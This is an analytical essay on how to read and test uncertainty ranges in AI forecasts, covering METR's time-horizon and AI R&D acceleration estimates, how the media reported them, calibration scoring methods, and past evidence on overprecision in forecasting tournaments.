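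The bottom row reflects a limit on what METR measures more than a flaw in the measurement. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained, and mostly drawn from software and research. A reader who applies the twelve-hour figure to every kind of job will be wrong by far more than the interval allows for.

The trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. The slope could still be biased if METR recruited better programmers for its harder tasks. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary programmer, and so underestimated the progress of recent models.

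METR also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps cover the same distance on METR's chart.

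In November 2026 METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should lower the upper ends of the intervals, because models will fail at more of them, but they are expensive to time. Lee estimates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Cotra notes that METR had already guessed the human times for many of its long tasks. More guesses would add to the kind of error that bootstrapping can't detect.

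Newsroom America also relays the magazine's view that people often misinterpreted the original chart. But its own summary gives four months as the doubling time for task length on that chart, whereas METR's note gives six to seven months for the long-run trend. Four months is closer to the recent pace. The choice of rate greatly affects extrapolations, since horizons would grow eightfold in a year at the four-month rate but no more than fourfold at the long-run rate.

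### Three ranges for one estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear criteria for success. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data.

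Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, gives all three of the estimate's ranges.

| Range | Central figure | What produces the range | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 3 times | about 2 | METR's judgement of all the evidence | none |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 1.9 | Statistical uncertainty in the growth of benchmark scores | 95% |
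| 1.1 to 2.9 times | none | The lowest and highest results from different ways of analysing the scores | none |

The two ranges have similar numbers but describe different kinds of uncertainty. The 95% interval shows how precisely the benchmark scores determine the growth rate if METR's main method of analysis is right. More scores would narrow that interval but wouldn't necessarily narrow the spread across methods, which might even widen if METR tried more methods. The spread has no probability attached, and a result at either end may come from a method that few analysts would defend. But its lower end, 1.1, is well below the 95% interval's lower end, 1.5, which shows that the choice of method can matter more than statistical noise.

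METR's figure also depends on the choice of models, and falls to 1.4 if it includes every developer's. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR based its judgement on more than the benchmarks, including evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR warns that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the doubling was the view of most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment. Readers therefore have to take the range from 1.3 to 3 largely on trust.

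### What the coverage kept

The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gave the central figure but left out all three ranges. The reporters still conveyed uncertainty by mentioning the redactions and the disagreements among METR's staff, and by calling the report "peppered with caveats". They also explained that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look bigger.

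But readers can't tell from these warnings how large the uncertainty is. "Around twice as fast" could mean between 1.9 and 2.1 times as fast, or between 1.3 and 3. With the wider range, Anthropic might be fitting anywhere from a little over 15 months to three years of its former progress into one year. The experiments on verbal and numerical uncertainty suggest that people will guess the range for themselves.

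Lack of space can't fully explain the omission. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter item that takes two minutes to read, covered the same report. It included the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure for all developers, and explained in a clause where each came from. Its readers got the widest spread, but not the 95% interval or METR's own judgement of how plausible the ends of that spread were.

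In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported METR's judgement as "CI ~1.3x-3x". METR had said only that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near either end. Many readers will assume that "CI" means a 95% interval, with a one-in-twenty chance of a value outside the range. If METR's staff had something closer to 80% in mind, the chance would be about one in five. The label also makes the range easy to confuse with the actual confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, which METR calculated from the benchmark scores.

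Two weeks after the report came out, Newsroom America gave it half a sentence in a piece about time horizons, saying that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". The piece left out the ranges and did not separate AI's contribution from the total acceleration. METR's factor of two covers acceleration from all causes, and METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, then on the simplest reading AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the speed-up due to AI alone would be a factor of 1.8.

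Companies sometimes leave the range out of their own public reports. In August 2026, according to Brinsa, Anthropic published a report that described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but still short of twofold. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". People who read only the public version could not have known how close to two the estimate was or how unsure the company had been.

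## How to test whether stated ranges are calibrated

The standard test of calibration is to take many ranges from the same forecaster and compare the share that contained the actual outcome with the stated level. One outcome is rarely enough to judge by, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five.

### Fixing the terms in advance

A range can be tested only if the forecaster commits to a probability, a definition and a date before anyone knows the outcome. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn anything from them, partly because so few met these conditions. One from 1964 said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It has a range but no probability, and it's unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count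 as reliable. Another from the same year expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Both forecasts fail the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become nuclear powers. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring an arsenal, so a country counted only if it made an official declaration backed by a verifiable test.

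"Better than all humans at all tasks" would fail the clairvoyance test unless the forecaster also said which tasks count and who decides. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites evidence that rephrasing a question about advanced AI can shift the median answer by decades. One solution is to name a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

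The scoring date affects the result because early events can be counted before late ones. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives many 80% ranges of 2.4 to 60 months, and someone scores them after 24 months. About 71% of the events have happened by then. The 10% that took less than 2.4 months already count as misses, but the 10% that will take more than 60 months are still pending. Among the events that have happened, 86% fall inside their ranges, so the forecaster looks too cautious. The scorer should wait until every range in the batch has either contained its outcome or expired.

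The scorer also has to decide beforehand which forecasts count, or the forecaster's admirers and critics will each choose the ones that support their view. And the forecaster mustn't have seen the answers, which is hard to ensure with language models. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many forms of "temporal leakage", in which information from after the supposed date of the forecast reaches the model.

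Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, guarded against leakage by using 1,000 questions whose answers emerged between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested only models whose documented knowledge ended before September 2025, and let them search news articles only up to August. Each model gave a 90% range for quantities such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. (None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage.)

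### Counting the hits

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 80% ranges should expect about sixteen of them to contain the outcome. If the forecasts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of doing much worse through bad luck. In each row below, 60% of the ranges contained the outcome.

| Number of 80% ranges | Hits | Chance of so few hits, or fewer, if the forecaster is calibrated |
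|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 26% |
| 10 | 6 | 12% |
| 20 | 12 | 3% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.1% |

Three hits out of five show very little about whether 80% ranges are calibrated, while twelve out of twenty are a fairly strong sign that the ranges are too narrow. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would get twelve or fewer hits about 3% of the time, but this is not the probability that the forecaster is calibrated. Twelve hits in twenty are about eight times as likely from someone whose ranges hold 60% of the time as from someone whose ranges hold 80% of the time. A reader who already had good reasons to trust the forecaster might still do so, but with less confidence.

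A poorly calibrated forecaster can also pass the test. Someone whose 80% ranges hold only 60% of the time has a 42% chance of getting thirteen or more out of twenty right. A perfect score suggests that the ranges are too wide, because a calibrated forecaster has only about a 1% chance of getting all twenty right.

### Forecasts that share a cause

These calculations assume that misses are independent of each other. Misses on AI milestones aren't, because the same advances in chips, algorithms and spending drive most of the milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI did better than most of the forecasters expected on all four questions about its test scores and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Underestimating the general pace of progress could have caused all four mistakes.

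Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of forecasts. If every pair of forecasts has the same correlation ρ between their hits, n forecasts carry as much information about coverage as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0 the formula gives n, and at ρ = 1 it gives one, because all the ranges then hold or fail together. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about two.

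Correlation between forecasts makes twelve hits in twenty weaker evidence of miscalibration. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error of the coverage (the typical size of its chance variation) is about nine percentage points, so 60% is more than two standard errors below 80%. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 29 points, and a shortfall of 20 points is within ordinary chance variation.

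Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two in this example. Asking about unrelated subjects helps more. Twenty forecasts on five unrelated subjects, four on each, count as eight independent ones if the correlation is 0.5 within a subject and zero between subjects. Anyone testing an AI forecaster should therefore spread the questions over different years and causes, for instance by including chip exports, company revenues and election results as well as benchmark scores. Monthly updates to a forecast of one event add almost nothing, since they will all be too early or all be too late.

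Nobody knows the correlation between AI milestones precisely, so the tester may have to guess it. If the correlation is 0.1, twenty forecasts provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones, which is enough to detect only ranges that are much too narrow.

### Where the outcomes fall

Counting hits treats an outcome near the median the same as one just inside the range. If the forecaster gave a full distribution, a tester can instead record the probability it gave to values no higher than the outcome. This probability is called the probability integral transform, or PIT, and *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) writes it as F(y), where y is the outcome.

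For a lognormal forecast with a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 2.4 to 60 months, an outcome of 12 months has a PIT of 0.5, because the forecaster gave a 50% chance to 12 months or less. An outcome of 24 months has a PIT of 0.71, and one of 90 months, 0.95.

If the forecaster is calibrated, a histogram of the values from many forecasts should be roughly flat between 0 and 1. With twenty outcomes and four equal bins, each bin should contain about five. If the values cluster at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, since too many outcomes landed in the tails. If they cluster in the middle, the distributions were too wide. If they cluster near 1, the outcomes keep coming later, or larger, than the forecaster expected.

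*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses the variance of these values to judge whether forecasts have the right spread. An even spread has a variance of 1/12. The largest possible variance is 1/4, which occurs when half the outcomes fall at the extreme bottom of their distributions and half at the extreme top. A variance well above 1/12 therefore suggests overprecision.

The PIT can reveal a mistake that a coverage test misses. Suppose all twenty outcomes come later than their medians, but sixteen still fall inside their 80% ranges. Coverage is exactly 80%, as it should be, but if the forecasts were independent and the medians sound, the chance of all twenty outcomes being late would be about one in a million.

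Neither method rewards sharpness, and a calibrated forecast that lacks it can, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, be uninformative.

### Making forecasters pay for width

Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a forecaster who always answers "between minus infinity and infinity" achieves perfect coverage. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u and an outcome x, it is

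- u − l, if x falls inside the range
- (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance from x to the nearer end, if x falls outside

Lower scores are better. α is the probability outside the range, so for an 80% range α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes the score's terms as two penalties, one for the range's width and one for missing the true value.

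Weighting misses by 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true range. For an 80% range, raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points whenever the outcome lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore helps if the chance of such an outcome is more than one in ten. The forecaster should keep raising the upper end until only a 10% chance remains above it and, by the same reasoning, keep lowering the other end until only a 10% chance remains below it, which gives their true 80% range. A score with this property is called "proper". *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) uses an equivalent rule to train forecasters, in which, for an 80% range, each unit of width is penalized a tenth as much as each unit of a miss.

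For durations, it makes sense to take logarithms before scoring, so that a takeoff twice as long as the upper limit gets the same penalty whether the limit was two months or two years. Qin and Andriushchenko do this to stop questions with very large answers from dominating the average. The table compares three 80% ranges for the length of a takeoff.

| 80% range | Width in logs | Score if it takes 12 months | Score if it takes 90 months |
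|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 24 months | ln 4 = 1.4 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| 2.4 to 60 months | ln 25 = 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.12 to 1,200 months | ln 10,000 = 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The last column adds the range's width to ten times the miss, which for both ranges is the natural log of 90 months divided by the upper end. For the first range, the miss is ln 3.75, or 1.32, and the total is 14.6. For the second, the miss is ln(90/60), or 0.41, and the total is 4.1 + 3.2 = 7.3.

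The third range runs from about four days to a century. It will almost certainly contain the outcome, but it scores worse than the middle range even when the middle range misses. The narrowest range scores best if the takeoff lasts one year and worst if it lasts seven and a half years. It beats the middle range for any outcome between about 5 and 29 months, including some slightly outside its own bounds.

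One score therefore can't show whose range was the right width; that takes scores from many forecasts. Someone who believes the lognormal forecast behind the middle range expects to score 4.4 on average by stating that range, 6.0 by stating the narrow one, and 9.2 by stating the enormous one.

Some tests ask a yes-or-no question instead of asking for a range, such as whether the takeoff will last more than 24 months. A forecaster can answer it well and still be badly wrong about the tail. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this in language models' forecasts of how a simulated strategy game would develop. More capable models did better on yes-or-no answers but worse when whole distributions were scored at the longest horizon, because they had set the upper tail too high. Scoring the same distributions at a single cut-off also hid the problem. Because the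 extremes matter so much in a takeoff forecast, a tester should score the range or the full distribution.

### What one event can show

The transition from AI that automates research to superintelligence will happen at most once. If it falls outside an 80% range, how much should that count against the forecaster?

The chance of a miss was 20% if the forecaster's 80% ranges really hold 80% of the time, and 50% if they hold only 50% of the time. The miss therefore favours 50% coverage by 2.5 to 1. A reader who was 90% sure of 80% coverage, and gave 50% coverage the other 10%, would still be 78% sure of 80% coverage after the miss. A hit would be even weaker evidence, favouring 80% coverage by only 1.6 to 1.

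One event can provide more evidence when two forecasters have published full distributions. Suppose their distributions for takeoff length are lognormal, with 80% ranges of 6 to 24 months and 2.4 to 60 months. A takeoff of 90 months would favour the wider forecast by about 120 to 1, because the narrower one gave such a length almost no probability. A takeoff of 12 months would favour the narrower one, but only by 2.3 to 1. A single outcome can thus nearly rule out a very confident forecast of that event, but it provides little evidence about how often the forecaster's ranges hold in general.

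The forecast might also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasts influence funding, recruitment and regulation. If a prediction of a one-year takeoff alarmed governments into slowing research, and the takeoff then lasted six years, a scorer would record a miss, even though one year might have been a good estimate if governments had ignored the warning.

### Updating when nothing has happened yet

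People often judge forecasters before the event occurs, especially when the median date passes without it. A calibrated forecaster should expect that to happen half the time, and should then give a later median.

The same forecast, with a median of 12 months and σ = 1.26, puts 71% of the probability on durations of up to 24 months. If 24 months pass without the event, those durations are ruled out and 29% of the original probability remains. The new median divides that 29% in half, with 14.5% on each side, which puts it about 45 months from the start.

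| Months passed without the event | New median, from the start | Median time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 28 months | 16 months |
| 24 | 45 months | 21 months |
| 36 | 62 months | 26 months |
| 60 | 95 months | 35 months |

The forecaster uses the original curve throughout, and the passing months only remove its early part. Yet in the first two years the median moves from one year to almost four, and the remaining wait gets longer. Anyone who watched only the median would think the forecaster kept promising the event and then postponing it. A slipping median therefore doesn't by itself prove that the forecaster made an error.

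Time passing without the event is still evidence, though. If a second forecaster had started with a median of 60 months and the same σ, they would have put the chance of 24 months passing without the event at 77%, compared with the first forecaster's 29%. The wait therefore favours the slower forecast by about 2.6 to 1, which is roughly as strong as the evidence one miss gave for 50% coverage over 80%.

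A better check is to track the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date. The first forecaster began with a 90% chance that it would happen within 60 months. There was a 71% chance that it would happen in the first 24 months, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 29% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 66%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 90% again. Over many unrelated events, a good forecaster's revisions to such probabilities should average about zero. If the revisions are nearly always downward, the original probabilities were too high.

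The size of a slip also helps show what caused it. After only one month without the event, the median in this example should move from 12 months to 12.5. A forecaster who moves it to 30 must have learned something else or found a mistake. Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. With a lognormal forecast of the same σ, those nine months without AGI would account for a slip of about eight months, so most of the change needs another explanation, such as the team's new model.

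### Ranges with no stated level

A range with no stated confidence level, like the factor of five, can't fail a coverage test. As Muehlhauser points out, being right half the time means something very different for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence than for one who claimed 90%.

The simplest remedy is to ask the forecaster for a confidence level, preferably before evidence starts to come in. Someone who struggles to give one could choose between two bets. One pays out if the takeoff lasts 2.4 to 60 months, and the other pays the same if a ball drawn from a bag of 80 red and 20 white balls is red. If they prefer the first bet, they think the range has more than an 80% chance of holding. The mix of balls can then be changed until they have no preference, and the percentage of red balls at that point is their confidence level.

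If the forecaster can't or won't say what probability a "plausible" range was meant to cover, a tester can try several levels, using a collection of ranges that the forecaster described in the same way. For example, if twelve out of twenty independent "plausible" ranges contained the outcome, the tester would compare that 60% with each level.

| If "plausible" meant | Chance of twelve or fewer hits |
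|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.04% |

This forecaster's "plausible" could well mean 50 to 70%, but it can hardly mean a calibrated 90%. If the forecaster uses the word consistently, readers could interpret the next "plausible" range the same way.

Another useful test is to ask for ranges at several confidence levels on the same question, as Qin and Andriushchenko did with 80%, 90% and 95%. A forecaster who gives nearly the same range for all three has probably not thought about the tails.

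No collection of resolved forecasts exists that is comparable to a factor-of-five range on a takeoff. The remaining option is to score the forecaster's ranges for nearer events, such as benchmark results or the growth of time horizons over the next year. This works only if skill on those questions is evidence of skill on the distant one.

### Does short-term calibration carry over?

Sarma and colleagues argue that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. AGI is a one-time event that, by their definition, hadn't occurred when they wrote, so no forecast of it has resolved in a way that would allow a coverage test. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a particular exam by a given year, but poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. The exam question is near-term, precise and similar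 to many earlier ones, while the question about general intelligence is none of these.

Some of the most relevant evidence for this worry comes from Merrill and colleagues, who studied quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing, as AI capabilities might. They measured the correlation between language models' general capability and the accuracy of their forecasts, where +1 means more capable models always did better and −1 means they always did worse. In the strategy game, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. For measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, it fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks. The more capable models were better at recognising the growth but then extended it too far.

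The reversal depended on the kind of growth. In artificial data that grew linearly before crashing, more capable models remained better at long range. Telling the models that the measles figures described a communicable disease also removed most of the reversal at twenty weeks. The study tested language models and ranked them by capability rather than by their earlier calibration, but it still shows that a short-term test can favour the forecasters who will do worst later.

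The Forecasting Research Institute found a different limitation in its tournament of 169 experts and experienced forecasters. Their accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The more accurate forecasters may still be right about the long term, but they don't share a view that others could adopt.

Tetlock and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, and they kept this advantage at 10 and 25 years. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors on their subject grew two and a half times as fast with distance. Accuracy therefore declined more slowly on the subject where specialists had an early advantage. But the study compared only two subjects, with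 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose questions about things that change slowly. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that some statistical models were reasonably calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, but the economic quantities they forecast tend to return to a stable average, and AI progress has no such average.

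The best reply to the objection is in the same RAND review, where Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard definitions and a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. They admit that nobody yet knows how to turn such records into weights for long-range forecasts. But the records would be useful even without that, because a poor short-range record is more informative than a good one. If someone's ranges for next year's benchmarks are too narrow, their ranges for an unprecedented takeoff are probably too narrow as well.

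Before a takeoff starts, a forecast of when it will end may reach decades ahead. Once AI has automated coding, a median of 12 months to the end of the takeoff falls within the period that the tournaments would cover. The forecaster would still be predicting something new, but could give fresh ranges for each step, such as how much AI will speed up research in the next three months.

A poor short-term record can suggest how much to widen a forecaster's ranges. Suppose that their 80% ranges hold only 60% of the time, and that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. To reach 80%, the ranges would have to be about 1.5 times as wide on that scale. A range of 2.4 to 60 months, which extends a factor of five either side of its median, would then extend a factor of almost twelve, from roughly one month to eleven and a half years. This assumes that the forecaster is no more overconfident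 about takeoffs than about benchmarks, and if they are, the wider range is still too narrow.

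## How past ranges have fared against outcomes

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people for ranges and counted how many contained the true value. The ranges are usually too narrow, by an amount that varies greatly with the subject and the wording of the question. Median forecasts about AI have also often predicted slower progress than happened.

### Students, developers and finance chiefs

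In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students at Harvard for 98% and 50% ranges around facts such as annual egg production in the United States. About one in fifty of the 98% ranges should have missed the true value, but in one part of the study about a third did. The 50% ranges contained the true value only about a third of the time, so they were too narrow as well.

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman estimated that some of the ranges people gave were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much those people knew about the subject. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain the true value only 39% of the time. People did better when they estimated the low and high ends separately, especially if they also estimated a middle value.

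Magne Jørgensen and colleagues found similar overprecision among software developers estimating how much work a project would take. When developers were 90% sure that the actual figure would fall between a minimum and a maximum, it typically did so only 60 to 70% of the time. These estimates resemble a takeoff forecast more closely than estimates of egg production do, since they concern how long unfinished work will take.

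Over ten years, the finance chiefs of American companies gave more than 13,300 ranges for the stock market's return, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. In one of the largest studies of such ranges, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported in 2013 that only 36% did.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and a single crash could put that return outside hundreds of ranges at once. But the ranges were also much narrower than the market's usual year-to-year swings, which the finance chiefs could have looked up, so they were too narrow regardless of their medians. Executives who gave ranges that were too narrow for the market also tended to do so for their own companies, which suggests that the habit carries over from one subject to another.

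### Why the ranges are too narrow

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people's ranges are too narrow because they start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it. Soll and Klayman's results count against this as the main cause. If it were, asking people to state a best guess should have made their ranges worse, and it didn't.

In 2007, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed another explanation, that people recall a few similar cases and assume all cases have the same spread. A small sample usually leaves out the extremes. Suppose a developer remembers five comparable projects and gives the shortest and longest as the range. If the new project is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six by length, it has a one-in-three chance of being the shortest or the longest. The range would then contain its length 67% of the time, which is about what Jørgensen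 found, although the match may be a coincidence.

Inconsistent widths also lower coverage. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. If errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the outcome about 48% of the time and the wide ones about 94%, for an average of 71%. The average falls below 80% because widening a range adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes.

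In experiments that Karl Halvor Teigen and Jørgensen published in 2005, people gave ranges of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence. When the researchers asked how sure people were of their own 90% ranges, some answers were 50% or lower. People were less overprecise when they chose a range without a set confidence level and then said how confident they were in it. A range with no stated confidence level may therefore be no narrower than one that has a stated level.

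### What practice and feedback achieve

Alpert and Raiffa showed their students how badly the students had done, urged them to spread out their extreme values and gave them new questions. This feedback improved the middle of the students' distributions much more than the tails. Their 50% ranges improved to contain about 44% of the true values, but about a fifth of the true values still fell outside their 98% ranges, ten times as many as there should have been.

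Weather forecasters do better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperatures included the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters said they would. Weather forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the result.

Changing how people are asked for a range can make it more reliable without any practice. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge had people assign a probability to each part of the full range of possible values. Ranges that the researchers calculated from these answers contained the true value more often than ranges people gave directly, probably because the method makes people consider values they would otherwise ignore.

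### Two years of benchmark forecasts

The first well-known test of AI forecasts began in 2021, when Steinhardt commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores AI would achieve by 30 June in each of the next four years (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The two main benchmarks were MATH, a set of maths contest problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

After one year, the true scores on both benchmarks lay in the far right tail of the forecast distributions. On MATH, the crowd's median forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, and the distribution was too narrow to allow for such a large error. A single model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7% to about 50%. Someone extrapolating small improvements might get the usual pace right and still miss a jump like this.

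In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both near the middle. The Hypermind crowd also did well on MATH, with a narrower distribution, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its predictions. Much of that error was in the crowd's median of 72.5%, which Steinhardt had said beforehand was too low because combining two existing models would give about 74.2%.

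The platform may have contributed to the narrow ranges. A participant commented on Steinhardt's article that, as he remembered it, an earlier version of Hypermind capped the width of the distributions people could enter. If so, any forecaster who was more uncertain than the cap allowed had to enter a range narrower than they believed.

Steinhardt also compared his distribution for MATH in 2024 with that of AI experts in another tournament. The medians were almost the same, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the result would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. He credits his practice at calibration for the difference, and says most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

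### Experts and superforecasters from 2022

That other tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, included specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
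| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, we can compare them with an 80% range, which leaves 10% of the probability beyond each end. Both groups' medians underestimated progress on all four questions. Three of the four results were beyond the fast end of the superforecasters' range, but only the Olympiad result was beyond the fast end of the experts'.

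At least one of the superforecasters' errors came from overlooking recent news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, because they failed to predict Minerva, which came out while they were forecasting. By June 2023 the record was already 69.6%. A forecaster who doesn't know the current score can give a range that seems wide but still misses the outcome.

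Technology sometimes moves more slowly than forecasters expect. In the same tournament, both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 60 times the actual figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts were further off on both questions. Scaling up every forecast of technological progress by the error on AI would have made the climate forecasts even worse.

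Across all questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to use a median from many people, but it doesn't show how wide the range around it should be.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

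The clearest published figures on the coverage of AI forecasts come from an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares 421 people's forecasts with the outcomes. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually confident of fast progress.

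| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
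| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that the forecasters claimed. The share was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions. These forecasters were far better calibrated than the finance chiefs, at least on benchmarks.

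This evidence is limited in several ways. Ranges were optional, and only 35 to 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest. The 906 ranges also cover just seven outcomes, several of which depend on the same AI models. And Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the coverage for that question may be based on the lower figure.

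The table also shows that an accurate group median doesn't imply accurate individual forecasts. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet more people's ranges missed the outcome than on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the known record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median, but each person's range had to be wide enough to cover their own error.

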